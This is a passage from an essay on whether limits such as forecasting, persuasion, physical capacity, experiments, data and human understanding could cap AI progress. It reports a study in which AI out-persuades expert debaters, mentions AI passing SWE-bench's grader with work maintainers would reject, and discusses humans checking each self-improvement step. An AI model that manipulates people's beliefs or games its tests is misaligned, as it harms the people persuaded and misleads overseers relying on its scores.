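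Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that sport is a special case because leagues work hard to keep matches uncertain. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* he estimates how much forecasting could still improve. He guesses that when a prediction market gives a 50 percent chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would give it 54 to 62 percent on average. The lower figure assumes that AI improves on top forecasters by as much as the markets in Reeves's study improved on simple models. The higher figure assumes a lead like that of chess programs over the best human players. Alexander acknowledges that these analogies are rough, but even the higher figure is far from certainty.

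Some of the gain in forecasting may come more from research than from judgment. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than a person's, and that its main advantage is being able to do a week's research in half an hour (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, Telling the Future, 2026). For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It still can't open some web pages that people can read, so at least part of the remaining error is easy to fix.

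If Reeves is right, forecasting would still be a poor guide to the limits of AI in general. He expects AI to become far better than people at most other things, and says judging superintelligence by its forecasts would be like judging it by how well it plays Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill.

### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's other example, persuasion, has held up less well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how much each kind of persuader changed their ratings, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

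| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but this didn't help them significantly. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write about 51 words per message and wait about a minute and a half before replying. Normally it wrote 294 words almost at once, which let it fit in far more factual claims.

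When the AI was limited to a coached champion's length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the champion. This fits the view that people can already make a short message almost as persuasive as it can be. But the result also undermines Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that speed is irrelevant to most real-world tasks. An AI doesn't have to write at human speed, and supplying more evidence was enough for it to beat every group of experts in the study.

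In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, which goes beyond changing an opinion on a questionnaire. However, Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that people often give to charity willingly, so the result doesn't show that AI could talk someone into seriously harming their own interests. Their exact prediction remains untested, partly because few ethics committees would approve the experiment. All the conversations were in text, so a skilled person might do better face to face.

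### Diagnosis

Medicine shows how far professionals can fall short of the best possible performance. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published that month in *Science*. Microsoft AI's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI found the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials did so 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

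The AI's score shows that at least 47 of the 64 percentage points the doctors missed on the hard cases were avoidable rather than caused by the messiness of disease. A team of specialists would probably have closed part of the gap, and the study doesn't show how the AI or the doctors would do with real patients, who forget symptoms and miss appointments. But unlike an election result, a disease is usually already present when a doctor looks for it, so more knowledge and better questions can uncover it.

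### When more thinking stops helping

Even perfect thinking may achieve little without the means to act on it. The neuroscientist Konrad Körding and the economist Ioana Marinescu call this *intelligence saturation*. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they give the example of a baseball player. A better brain would help him hit more balls, but some are too fast or too far away for his body to reach, however well he predicts their path.

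Their model divides the economy into an intelligence sector, whose work people could do remotely on a computer, and a physical sector, which needs bodies, machines and buildings. AI can expand the intelligence sector very quickly, but the physical sector grows slowly. The sectors are complements, so each is worth more when there is more of the other. For example, a perfect lesson plan still needs someone to manage the classroom, and a better drug design still needs a clinical trial.

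The formula used earlier for AI experiments shows how this produces saturation. Let I be the amount of intelligence and P the physical capacity, with both equal to 1 at the start, and let output be

2/(1/I + 1/P)

Doubling I raises output by 33 percent, a second doubling adds 20 percent, and a third adds 11 percent. With P fixed, output never reaches 2, but doubling P doubles that limit. Saturation therefore limits output permanently only if physical capacity stops growing. Otherwise, it slows the economy's growth to the pace of its factories and machines instead of its software.

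The formula is a simple illustration, and Körding and Marinescu stress that the result depends on how easily intelligence can replace physical work. If replacement is easy enough, output has no maximum. Depending on the settings, their model's results range from AI having little effect to an economic singularity, and the settings they consider most realistic give results between these extremes. In many versions of the model, wages rise at first, because AI makes physical work more valuable, and then fall as people who have lost office jobs compete for physical ones.

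A reader of their article objected that AI could design robots, and factories to build more robots, so physical capacity would grow along with intelligence. This would take time, since American manufacturing projects costing over $100 million take more than two years to build on average. But a model that holds physical growth to its historical pace assumes, rather than shows, that AI can't speed it up. The baseball example has the same weakness, because it assumes the limits of a batter's body, when an engineer who wanted to hit every ball could build a machine to do it.

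Saturation also does more to limit what a superintelligence could accomplish than to prevent one from existing. Superintelligence is defined by performance on cognitive tasks, and improving AI software is mostly work in the intelligence sector, though it also needs chips.

### Waiting for experiments

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the most optimistic people in AI, but he expects the physical world to slow it down. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) lists five things that limit what extra intelligence can achieve. Processes in the outside world take time, such as the growth of cells and animals. Data may be missing. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws and habits restrict what people will allow. Finally, the laws of physics limit what is possible. Amodei thinks that greater intelligence will make it possible to get around many of these obstacles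 over time, but not the laws of physics.

*The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, a sceptical Korea Times column by Gautam Mukunda of Yale, takes one example from Amodei's essay. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose between them, and it isn't clear that a superintelligence could do better without that data. Mukunda also cites the atomic bomb. The Los Alamos laboratory, with its famous physicists, accounted for only 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80 percent went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

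A recent survey suggests that testing is already holding some scientists back. In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. A backlog can grow even if testing has sped up, because new hypotheses may arrive faster than scientists can test them. So the survey is evidence that the bottleneck has moved towards experiments, but not that science as a whole has stopped accelerating.

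The usual reply is that better minds need fewer experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could collect experience on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay came from the software learning inefficiently. This is a good answer where the learner makes poor use of existing evidence, or where researchers waste time on badly chosen experiments.

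But some questions require a minimum amount of evidence. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51 percent of the time. In 100 flips, the biased coin would average only one more head than the fair one, while chance typically shifts the count by about five. The expected difference reaches twice the typical variation after about 10,000 flips. A genius with 100 results can't tell which coin she has any better than anyone else can, unless she can learn about the bias another way, such as by examining the coin. Drug trials need many patients for the same reason.

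Running experiments in parallel solves this problem when the trials are independent. For example, ten thousand patients can take a drug in the same month. But it doesn't help when the delay is part of what researchers want to measure. Finding out whether patients survive for five years takes five years, even with a million patients. If each new drug depends on the results of the last trial, four rounds take 20 years. A much better scientist might need only one round, which would save 15 years. To avoid the remaining five-year wait, she would have to find an early sign that reliably predicts survival, such as a change in the blood, and someone would first have to check that it does.

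Simulation can replace experiments when people know the rules and can compute their consequences accurately enough. Engineers already test aircraft designs this way. Simulation works much less well for a disease whose mechanism nobody understands, because it contains only the rules that people have put into it or that a model has learned from data. A simulated accelerator can show what each theory of particle physics predicts, but not which theory is true.

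Amodei's forecast takes these delays into account. He thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten, about ten times the normal pace, even though AI might think far more than ten times as fast as people. Most experiments on AI software, by contrast, run on computers and take minutes to months, so an intelligence explosion could be well advanced before the first five-year drug trial it led to had finished.

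## Can AI learn beyond what humans have taught it?

AI can learn beyond what people have taught it when something other than human opinion can reliably check its work. A model that only imitates human text has no obvious way to become much better than the people who wrote that text, and a model that trains only on its own text gets worse. Training with a game or a proof checker avoids both problems, and AI has already found proofs that no person had found. It is much less clear how AI would learn skills that nothing inside a data centre can check, such as running a company.

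### Why imitation might stall

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a collection of mostly human text. Training rewards it for matching the probabilities in that text, whether or not the writers were right. If 60 percent of writers get a fact wrong, a model that imitates them perfectly also gets it wrong 60 percent of the time. More computation would only make the model imitate them more exactly.

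An imitator can still beat the people it imitates by averaging out their mistakes. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of online chess games. One model was trained only on games between players rated up to 1,000 and another on games between players rated up to 1,300, yet both reached about 1,500. They did so only when they nearly always played the move they gave the highest probability, instead of choosing among moves in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose weak players find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise spread their choices across a dozen bad ones. The best move is then the most common, so a model that always picks the most common move plays better than any of them.

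This works only if people make different mistakes. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them, and further tests showed that the method fails when the data isn't varied enough. If nearly everyone overlooks a move for the same reason, that move won't win a majority vote. Averaging can therefore make a model somewhat better than the people it learned from, but it can't produce an idea that none of them had.

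### Learning from a checker

Developers go beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check. The model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the choices that led to correct answers more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model generates its own reasoning steps, so people don't have to write or rate them. Developers can therefore train a model on problems they don't know how to solve, as long as they have a way to recognise a correct answer.

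DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and according to Transformer it mastered the game in only four hours. David Silver, who led that project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, expect this approach to spread. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that new AI agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from experience. They also argue that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*).

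Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mainly makes it use existing ones more reliably. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a small model on 120 problems from an American mathematics competition for school students. Reinforcement learning raised its success rate on a single attempt from 10 to 19.3 percent. The researchers then had the original model write the answers, but wherever the two models' first-choice tokens differed, they used the trained model's. These substitutions replaced about 4 percent of tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the gain. Just making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35 percent.

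Training had also made the model's answers less varied. With 256 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 61.4 percent of the problems, while the combination of the two models solved 67.5 percent.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a further difficulty. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, because it has no successful attempt to reinforce. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt has a 15 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, but with a one-in-a-million chance, it will almost certainly fail all 16. The paper argues that the model then needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum, before rewards can teach it anything.

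Results from a small model on school competition problems are weak evidence about the leading systems, though. Making old abilities more reliable can also lead to new results. If a solution has 20 steps and a model has a one in ten chance of choosing each step correctly, it would need about 10^20 attempts to guess the whole chain. If it could confirm each step before moving on, it would need only about 200 attempts at single steps. Few real problems divide so neatly, but the example shows how a model can reach a result it would almost never produce by chance.

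Only some of the tasks people do can be checked objectively. An essay or a business plan, for example, has no equivalent of a proof checker. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training without answer keys, calls training's dependence on objective answers a "bottleneck of verifiability".

### When models train on their own output

If human data runs short, AI companies can train models on text written by other models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed that this can make models much worse. They trained a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They gave each model a passage about medieval church towers to continue. The first wrote muddled architectural history, while the tenth listed jackrabbits with tails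 of various colours.

When AI models train on text written by earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one in a thousand of a model's sentences mentions a certain building, and the next model trains on a thousand of those sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the building is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the next model never learns about the building, and neither will models trained on its text. Over many generations, the text loses more and more of its variety, which is called *model collapse*.

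The jackrabbit example makes the decline in the experiment look more complete than it was. Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations scored worse than 34 but still learned part of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

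### Keeping real data, or adding a verifier

Shumailov's main experiment threw the original data away, which an AI company has no reason to do. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data with adding to it. They trained language models on simple children's stories and had each model write a new set. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories, later models did as well as the first or better. (The "real" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

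They also proved a version of this for a simple statistical model. If each generation's data replaces the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so 100 generations add 100 times as much as one. If the data accumulates, the new data makes up only 1/i of the total by generation i, and the error it adds is proportional to 1/i². The total is then proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

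which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow.

In an image model that Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested, error still rose when the data was kept, though much more slowly. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which collapse persisted even with a mix of real and synthetic data, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Some of this disagreement is about how model collapse is defined. *Position* (2025), a critique of the field, found eight definitions, some of which conflict. A small permanent loss of quality counts as collapse under some definitions, but it would hardly stop AI progress.

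Filtered synthetic data can even improve a model. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it on its own output 40 times. The digits degenerated without a filter, but when a verifier rejected bad ones, they became sharp and looked comparable to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

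The verifier adds information that the model lacks, but it also limits how much the model can improve. For a simple mathematical case, Yi and colleagues proved that repeated retraining moves the model towards the answers the verifier favours. If the verifier is slightly wrong, the early gains level off and may reverse. Making the verifier stricter changes how fast the model gets there, but not where it ends up. This problem affects human and AI judges of essays, but not a correct proof checker judging whether a proof is valid.

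### Does collapse rule out a singularity?

Hector Zenil, a researcher at King's College London, thinks model collapse undermines the idea of a singularity. In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, Zenil (2026) assumes that runaway self-improvement requires AI to become independent of outside data, so that the share of real data in each round of training falls towards zero. He argues that the model must then lose variety and drift away from the truth.

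Drift is easy to illustrate. Let e be the model's error about some average, such as the average height of a building. After each round,

new e = (1 − α)e + random noise

Each round, the real data shrinks the old error by a fraction α, and the noise adds new error. If α is 1 percent, the error settles at about seven times the noise from a single round. If α is zero, nothing corrects the error, and it typically reaches ten times the single-round noise after 100 rounds and 100 times after 10,000.

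Zenil also uses the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. A model therefore can't learn anything new about the world by copying its own text.

This is a sound objection to an AI that endlessly imitates itself, but a singularity doesn't require that. In this example, even 1 percent of real data limits the drift, and AI companies can keep their old data. Good's loop also gets new information from tests of whether each new design is better.

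AI can sometimes learn beyond what humans have taught it without new information. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine the best move in every position, but nobody can see that move just by reading them. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by working out the consequences of rules it already had.

Zenil accepts part of this. He exempts systems whose correct answers are built into a formal environment that a computer can run. In a revised version of the paper, he adds that he doesn't deny that neural networks can produce new ideas. He writes there that the important question is whether an idea survives a test that the model's own beliefs don't decide. He proposes adding a search for short programs that explain the data, but proof checkers and laboratory experiments are also tests of this kind. His remaining objection, that open-ended work has no perfect verifier, is harder to answer.

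### Walls that fell

On several tests that once seemed far beyond AI, scores have gone from very low to high in less than two years. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many subjects, the best score was 8 percent in early 2025. Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in November 2026. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, the best score was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10 percent in early 2026, so most of that rise took only months.

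These scores show that the early results were not the limit. They are weaker evidence about open-ended work, because both tests use questions with definite answers, which suit reinforcement learning best. *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, from Scale AI, which helped build the exam, warned that a high score would not by itself suggest that AI could do research on its own.

A score can also rise because developers have trained a model for that type of test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on it, nearly four times the previous record. The model improved much less on Witness, a private set of similar puzzles, and did worse than its predecessor when one game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks this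 pattern fits training on that type of puzzle. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 credit better reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

The newest models are still uneven in ability. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, by the business professor Ethan Mollick in One Useful Thing, describes Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, but still well behind them in important parts of many tasks.

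### Reed's Goodhart singularity

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, thinks this unevenness will continue even after AI automates its own research. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) starts from the claim that getting good at most things takes practice. AI has improved most at the tasks its developers gave it to practise. For example, the start-up Mechanize builds practice environments for AI. One engineer typically spends a week on each environment to fix a single weakness in a leading model.

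Reed argues that AI companies lack practice material for most jobs. The internet is full of descriptions of work and advice about it, but has few records of people doing it step by step. Training AI on such descriptions and advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Programming is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself.

The usual answer is that AI will become more sample-efficient, meaning it will need less data to learn a skill. It has plenty of room to improve, since teenagers learn to drive with far less practice than self-driving cars have needed. But Reed replies that even a huge improvement won't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

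He doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. An AI can't build a realistic simulation of a job it doesn't understand, and it can't tell whether practicing in the simulation is making it better at the real job. In business, some information doesn't exist until a product goes on sale, because customers reveal what they want by what they buy.

An isolated AI would therefore end up improving its scores on its own tests. Reed takes his title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. His best evidence comes from SWE-bench, a programming test. The software's human maintainers would reject almost half of the AI submissions that the test's automatic grader accepts. If scores can mislead this much in programming, where checking is comparatively easy, they could mislead far more in management or politics.

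Reed thinks superintelligence is possible, but that progress towards it will slow because AI will have to learn most skills by working throughout the economy. In his view, an AI that was superhuman only at AI research wouldn't be a superintelligence. He also told Transformer that AI research depends on skills that people have never written down. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained what they were doing, he would expect the recording to take months and the first attempt to fail.

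His argument is weakest where he infers "no skill" from "no data". A new employee also starts with no experience of the job, but often becomes useful within months. People already have a good way of learning, and an AI might develop one too.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the estimate of software's ceiling, makes this argument in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He distinguishes a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm can learn either game. Engineers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, but people now use it to study string theory.

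Davidson expects automated researchers to first develop an algorithm that learns from as little data as a person does, and then to teach AI the jobs of the wider economy. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from.

He accepts that data problems would slow the explosion in two ways. AI companies now improve their data partly by paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to produce better examples itself, which takes more thought and computing power. AI also learned today's methods from millions of human articles and programs. There will be none about a method it has just invented, so at first it may use that method less well than existing ones.

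Davidson argues that neither problem stops progress from accelerating, because each makes every step harder by a similar factor. Suppose three successive advances would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If data problems make each one take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and each still takes half as long as the one before. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

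This depends on the factor staying roughly constant. If data problems made the first advance take twice as long, the second four times and the third eight times, each would take 24 months and there would be no acceleration. Davidson has a good reason to expect a constant factor for missing textbooks, since every new method starts without any. The case is weaker for checking, because people may find it harder to judge each new system as AI moves further beyond their abilities, and an AI judge may share the faults of the system it judges.

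His conclusion also allows for long delays before and after the explosion. He thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. After the explosion, companies might refuse to share records of how they work, although he expects competition to overcome this in most industries within about a year.

### What would settle it

Reed and Davidson disagree about whether an AI that practises almost entirely on digital tasks could find, and recognise, a way of learning that also works outside the data centre. Davidson thinks the range of digital tasks is wide enough for this. If an algorithm developed on mathematics and programming can also learn accounting software and old government computer systems, he expects it to learn physical and social work too. Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell good learning algorithms from bad ones without testing them on real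 problems. Transformer describes this mainly as a dispute about timing. One side expects AI to start transforming the world within months of automating its own research, and the other thinks the necessary breakthroughs could take five years, 20 years or longer.

An experiment could test the disputed premise. Researchers would take several learning algorithms developed only on digital tasks and rank them by how little data they need to learn those tasks. They would then give each algorithm the same unfamiliar real-world jobs, with no more experience than a human trainee gets, and judge its performance by outside results, such as whether customers came back. If the algorithms that did best on digital tasks also did best in the real jobs, and learned them about as quickly as people, Davidson would be right on this point. If the digital ranking predicted little about performance in the real jobs,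 automated researchers would be optimising the wrong thing, as Reed expects.

Current results are only indirect evidence, because they concern what a trained network can already do, while Davidson's argument is about how quickly a new algorithm could learn. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic's report that Fable 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for. This is encouraging evidence that skills can transfer from digital to physical work, but Opus 5's trouble with unfamiliar puzzles points the other way.

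## Do the limits of human understanding hold machines back?

Human understanding limits AI progress only where a person has to design, check or approve each step. Where one program can check another's work, progress can continue without anyone understanding it, as has already happened in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Other programs confirmed the proof within a day, although nobody, including Alpöge, fully understood it at the time.

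### What lies beyond Vinge's horizon

Vinge based his prediction horizon on a comparison with evolution. People can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection could. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his 1993 essay, he argued that machines running such simulations much faster than people can would differ from us as radically as we differ from other animals. At that point, he wrote, "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

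This could mean that people won't be able to predict what a superintelligence does in particular, or that they won't be able to predict anything at all. Yudkowsky has long used chess to separate the two. A spectator rated 1,000 can't foresee the moves of a player rated 2,800. If she could foresee them all, she could play them herself and would be just as strong. But she can foresee who will win. Under the standard rating formula, a player who is D points ahead of an opponent should score this share of the available points:

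1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

The stronger player is rated 800 points above an opponent rated 2,000 and should score 99 percent against them. The spectator can work this out without understanding the moves.

The Riemann hypothesis was a similar case. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that it was true, so the conclusion surprised nobody, but they did not foresee the proof or when it would come. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Problem by the end of 2026.

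The spectator's forecast depends on knowing what the stronger player wants. If he were trying to lose, the same ratings would point to the opposite result, and nobody knows how to be sure what a superintelligence would want. The spectator also knows the rules of chess, whereas a superintelligence might find moves that people didn't know were possible, much as unreleased models recently found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Despite these serious gaps, people can still predict that a superintelligence couldn't send a signal faster than light or read a message protected by a one-time random key.

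Vinge didn't hold the stronger view consistently either. He predicted events beyond his own horizon when he forecast that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably arrive within the next century.

### Are some truths closed to human minds?

People might be unable to predict a superintelligence's ideas, or even to understand them once it explained them. The philosopher Colin McGinn described one way understanding could fail in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind *cognitively closed* to something if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that thing. Monkeys, for example, are cognitively closed to electrons, even though electrons are real.

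McGinn thought people cannot understand the explanation of consciousness. They can observe their experiences by looking inward, and cells and signals by studying the brain, but he thought neither method could give them the concept needed to understand how the brain produces experience. He considered the connection between the two an ordinary part of nature that a different kind of mind might grasp.

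The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which people may be able to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one where it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Chomsky argues that any ability comes with such limits. The inborn structure that lets a child learn a language from scattered examples also rules out other ways of thinking.

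If McGinn and Chomsky are right, a superintelligence might have concepts that it could not teach to anyone. People could then judge its ideas only by their results.

Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that the monkey is a poor comparison. Monkeys can't even understand a question about electrons, but people can ask how a brain produces consciousness, and language lets them keep building new concepts out of old ones. McGinn could reply that asking a question may take fewer concepts than answering it. It is also very hard to show that any particular question is closed to humans, because people can fail for a long time at a question that is merely difficult, as they did for 167 years with the Riemann hypothesis.

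The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that any other computer can. Deutsch thinks human minds are universal in a similar way, so people can understand any explanation that any mind can, given enough time and memory. On this view, a superintelligence would surpass people only in speed and memory, and technology could give people more of both.

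But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. John Searle pointed out in 1980 that a person who spoke no Chinese could follow a program's instructions for answering questions in Chinese without understanding any of the conversation. So the universality of computers shows at most that people could work through any explanation, not that they could understand it. Deutsch can reply that understanding is itself a computation, which a suitably enlarged human mind could run, but it is unclear how much of that mind would still be human.

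"Given enough time" can mean many years. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of Alpöge's proof as 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was over 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke. A mathematician who read two pages an hour, 2,000 hours a year, would need 15 years to finish the 60,000 pages.

Neither view implies that machines will stop where people do. The limits McGinn describes are specific to a kind of mind, so a limit on people isn't evidence that AI has the same one. AI may have different blind spots. The universality Deutsch attributes to people would also apply to a capable enough AI. The two views differ on whether people could ever catch up with such machines.

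### When people have to check every step

Suppose an AI takes 60 days to design its first improvement to itself, and each later improvement takes half as long as the one before. Ten improvements take 120 days. If people spend 30 days checking each one before the AI may continue, the same ten take 420 days. After that, each further improvement takes about 30 days however fast the AI becomes, so progress continues but no longer accelerates.

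The delay would grow if the improvements became harder to check. If the first check took 30 days and each later one took 50 percent longer than the one before, the tenth would take more than three years.

Mathematicians faced this problem before it arose in AI. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber*, a Spanish account of computer-checked proofs, twelve referees studied the proof for four years and could say only that they were 99 percent sure of it. In 2003 Hales announced a project to have a computer check the proof, and he finished it in 2014.

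Much of that work was translation, because a computer can check a proof only if every step is written in a formal language. AI can now do the translating. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created the formal language Lean, says that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a five-year project to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and that AI did it in 11 days.

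### How machines checked the Riemann proof

Alpöge released his proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. A large outer part of Lean turns this code into very simple logical steps, and a small core, the kernel, checks each one. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that Claude and the kernel work very differently, which makes it less circular for one program to check the other. Claude is statistical and makes mistakes, while the kernel applies fixed rules literally.

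The kernel could still have a bug, so programmers have written several versions in different languages. The same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. One version checked the whole Riemann proof in 28 minutes. Two other checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an invalid proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

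People still had something to check. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises:

- Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove exactly that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

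Software can answer the last three. The first needs someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to mean. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes up one line and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. So people had to check only that line and the definitions behind it, instead of 17 million lines. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that takes over part of this job by checking whether a formal statement is faithful to the original claim.

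A successful Lean check covers only the proof written in code. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof published with it. The theorem stands, but anyone who learns the argument from the written version is learning a proof that Lean never checked.

### Proved before anyone understands it

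For most of history, nobody could check a proof without following its reasoning, so a proof that convinced mathematicians also gave them an explanation. The proof assistant Lean can check a proof without providing that explanation. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard on the consequence: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Many mathematicians had already objected to this kind of progress. In September, after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They argued that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding. A person who solved a famous problem usually needed new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that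 AI companies racing to produce answers will disrupt this process, and that producing true-or-false verdicts faster and faster "could destroy fertile ground". More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September.

Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agreed with much of the letter but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects that mathematicians have different goals. Some solve problems in order to understand, but for others understanding is a means of solving problems, and he doesn't think these mathematicians have the wrong temperament.

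In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always built on theorems they haven't fully understood. For example, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In the second response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding, but thinks they should have criticised their own institutions for rewarding the number of papers people publish.

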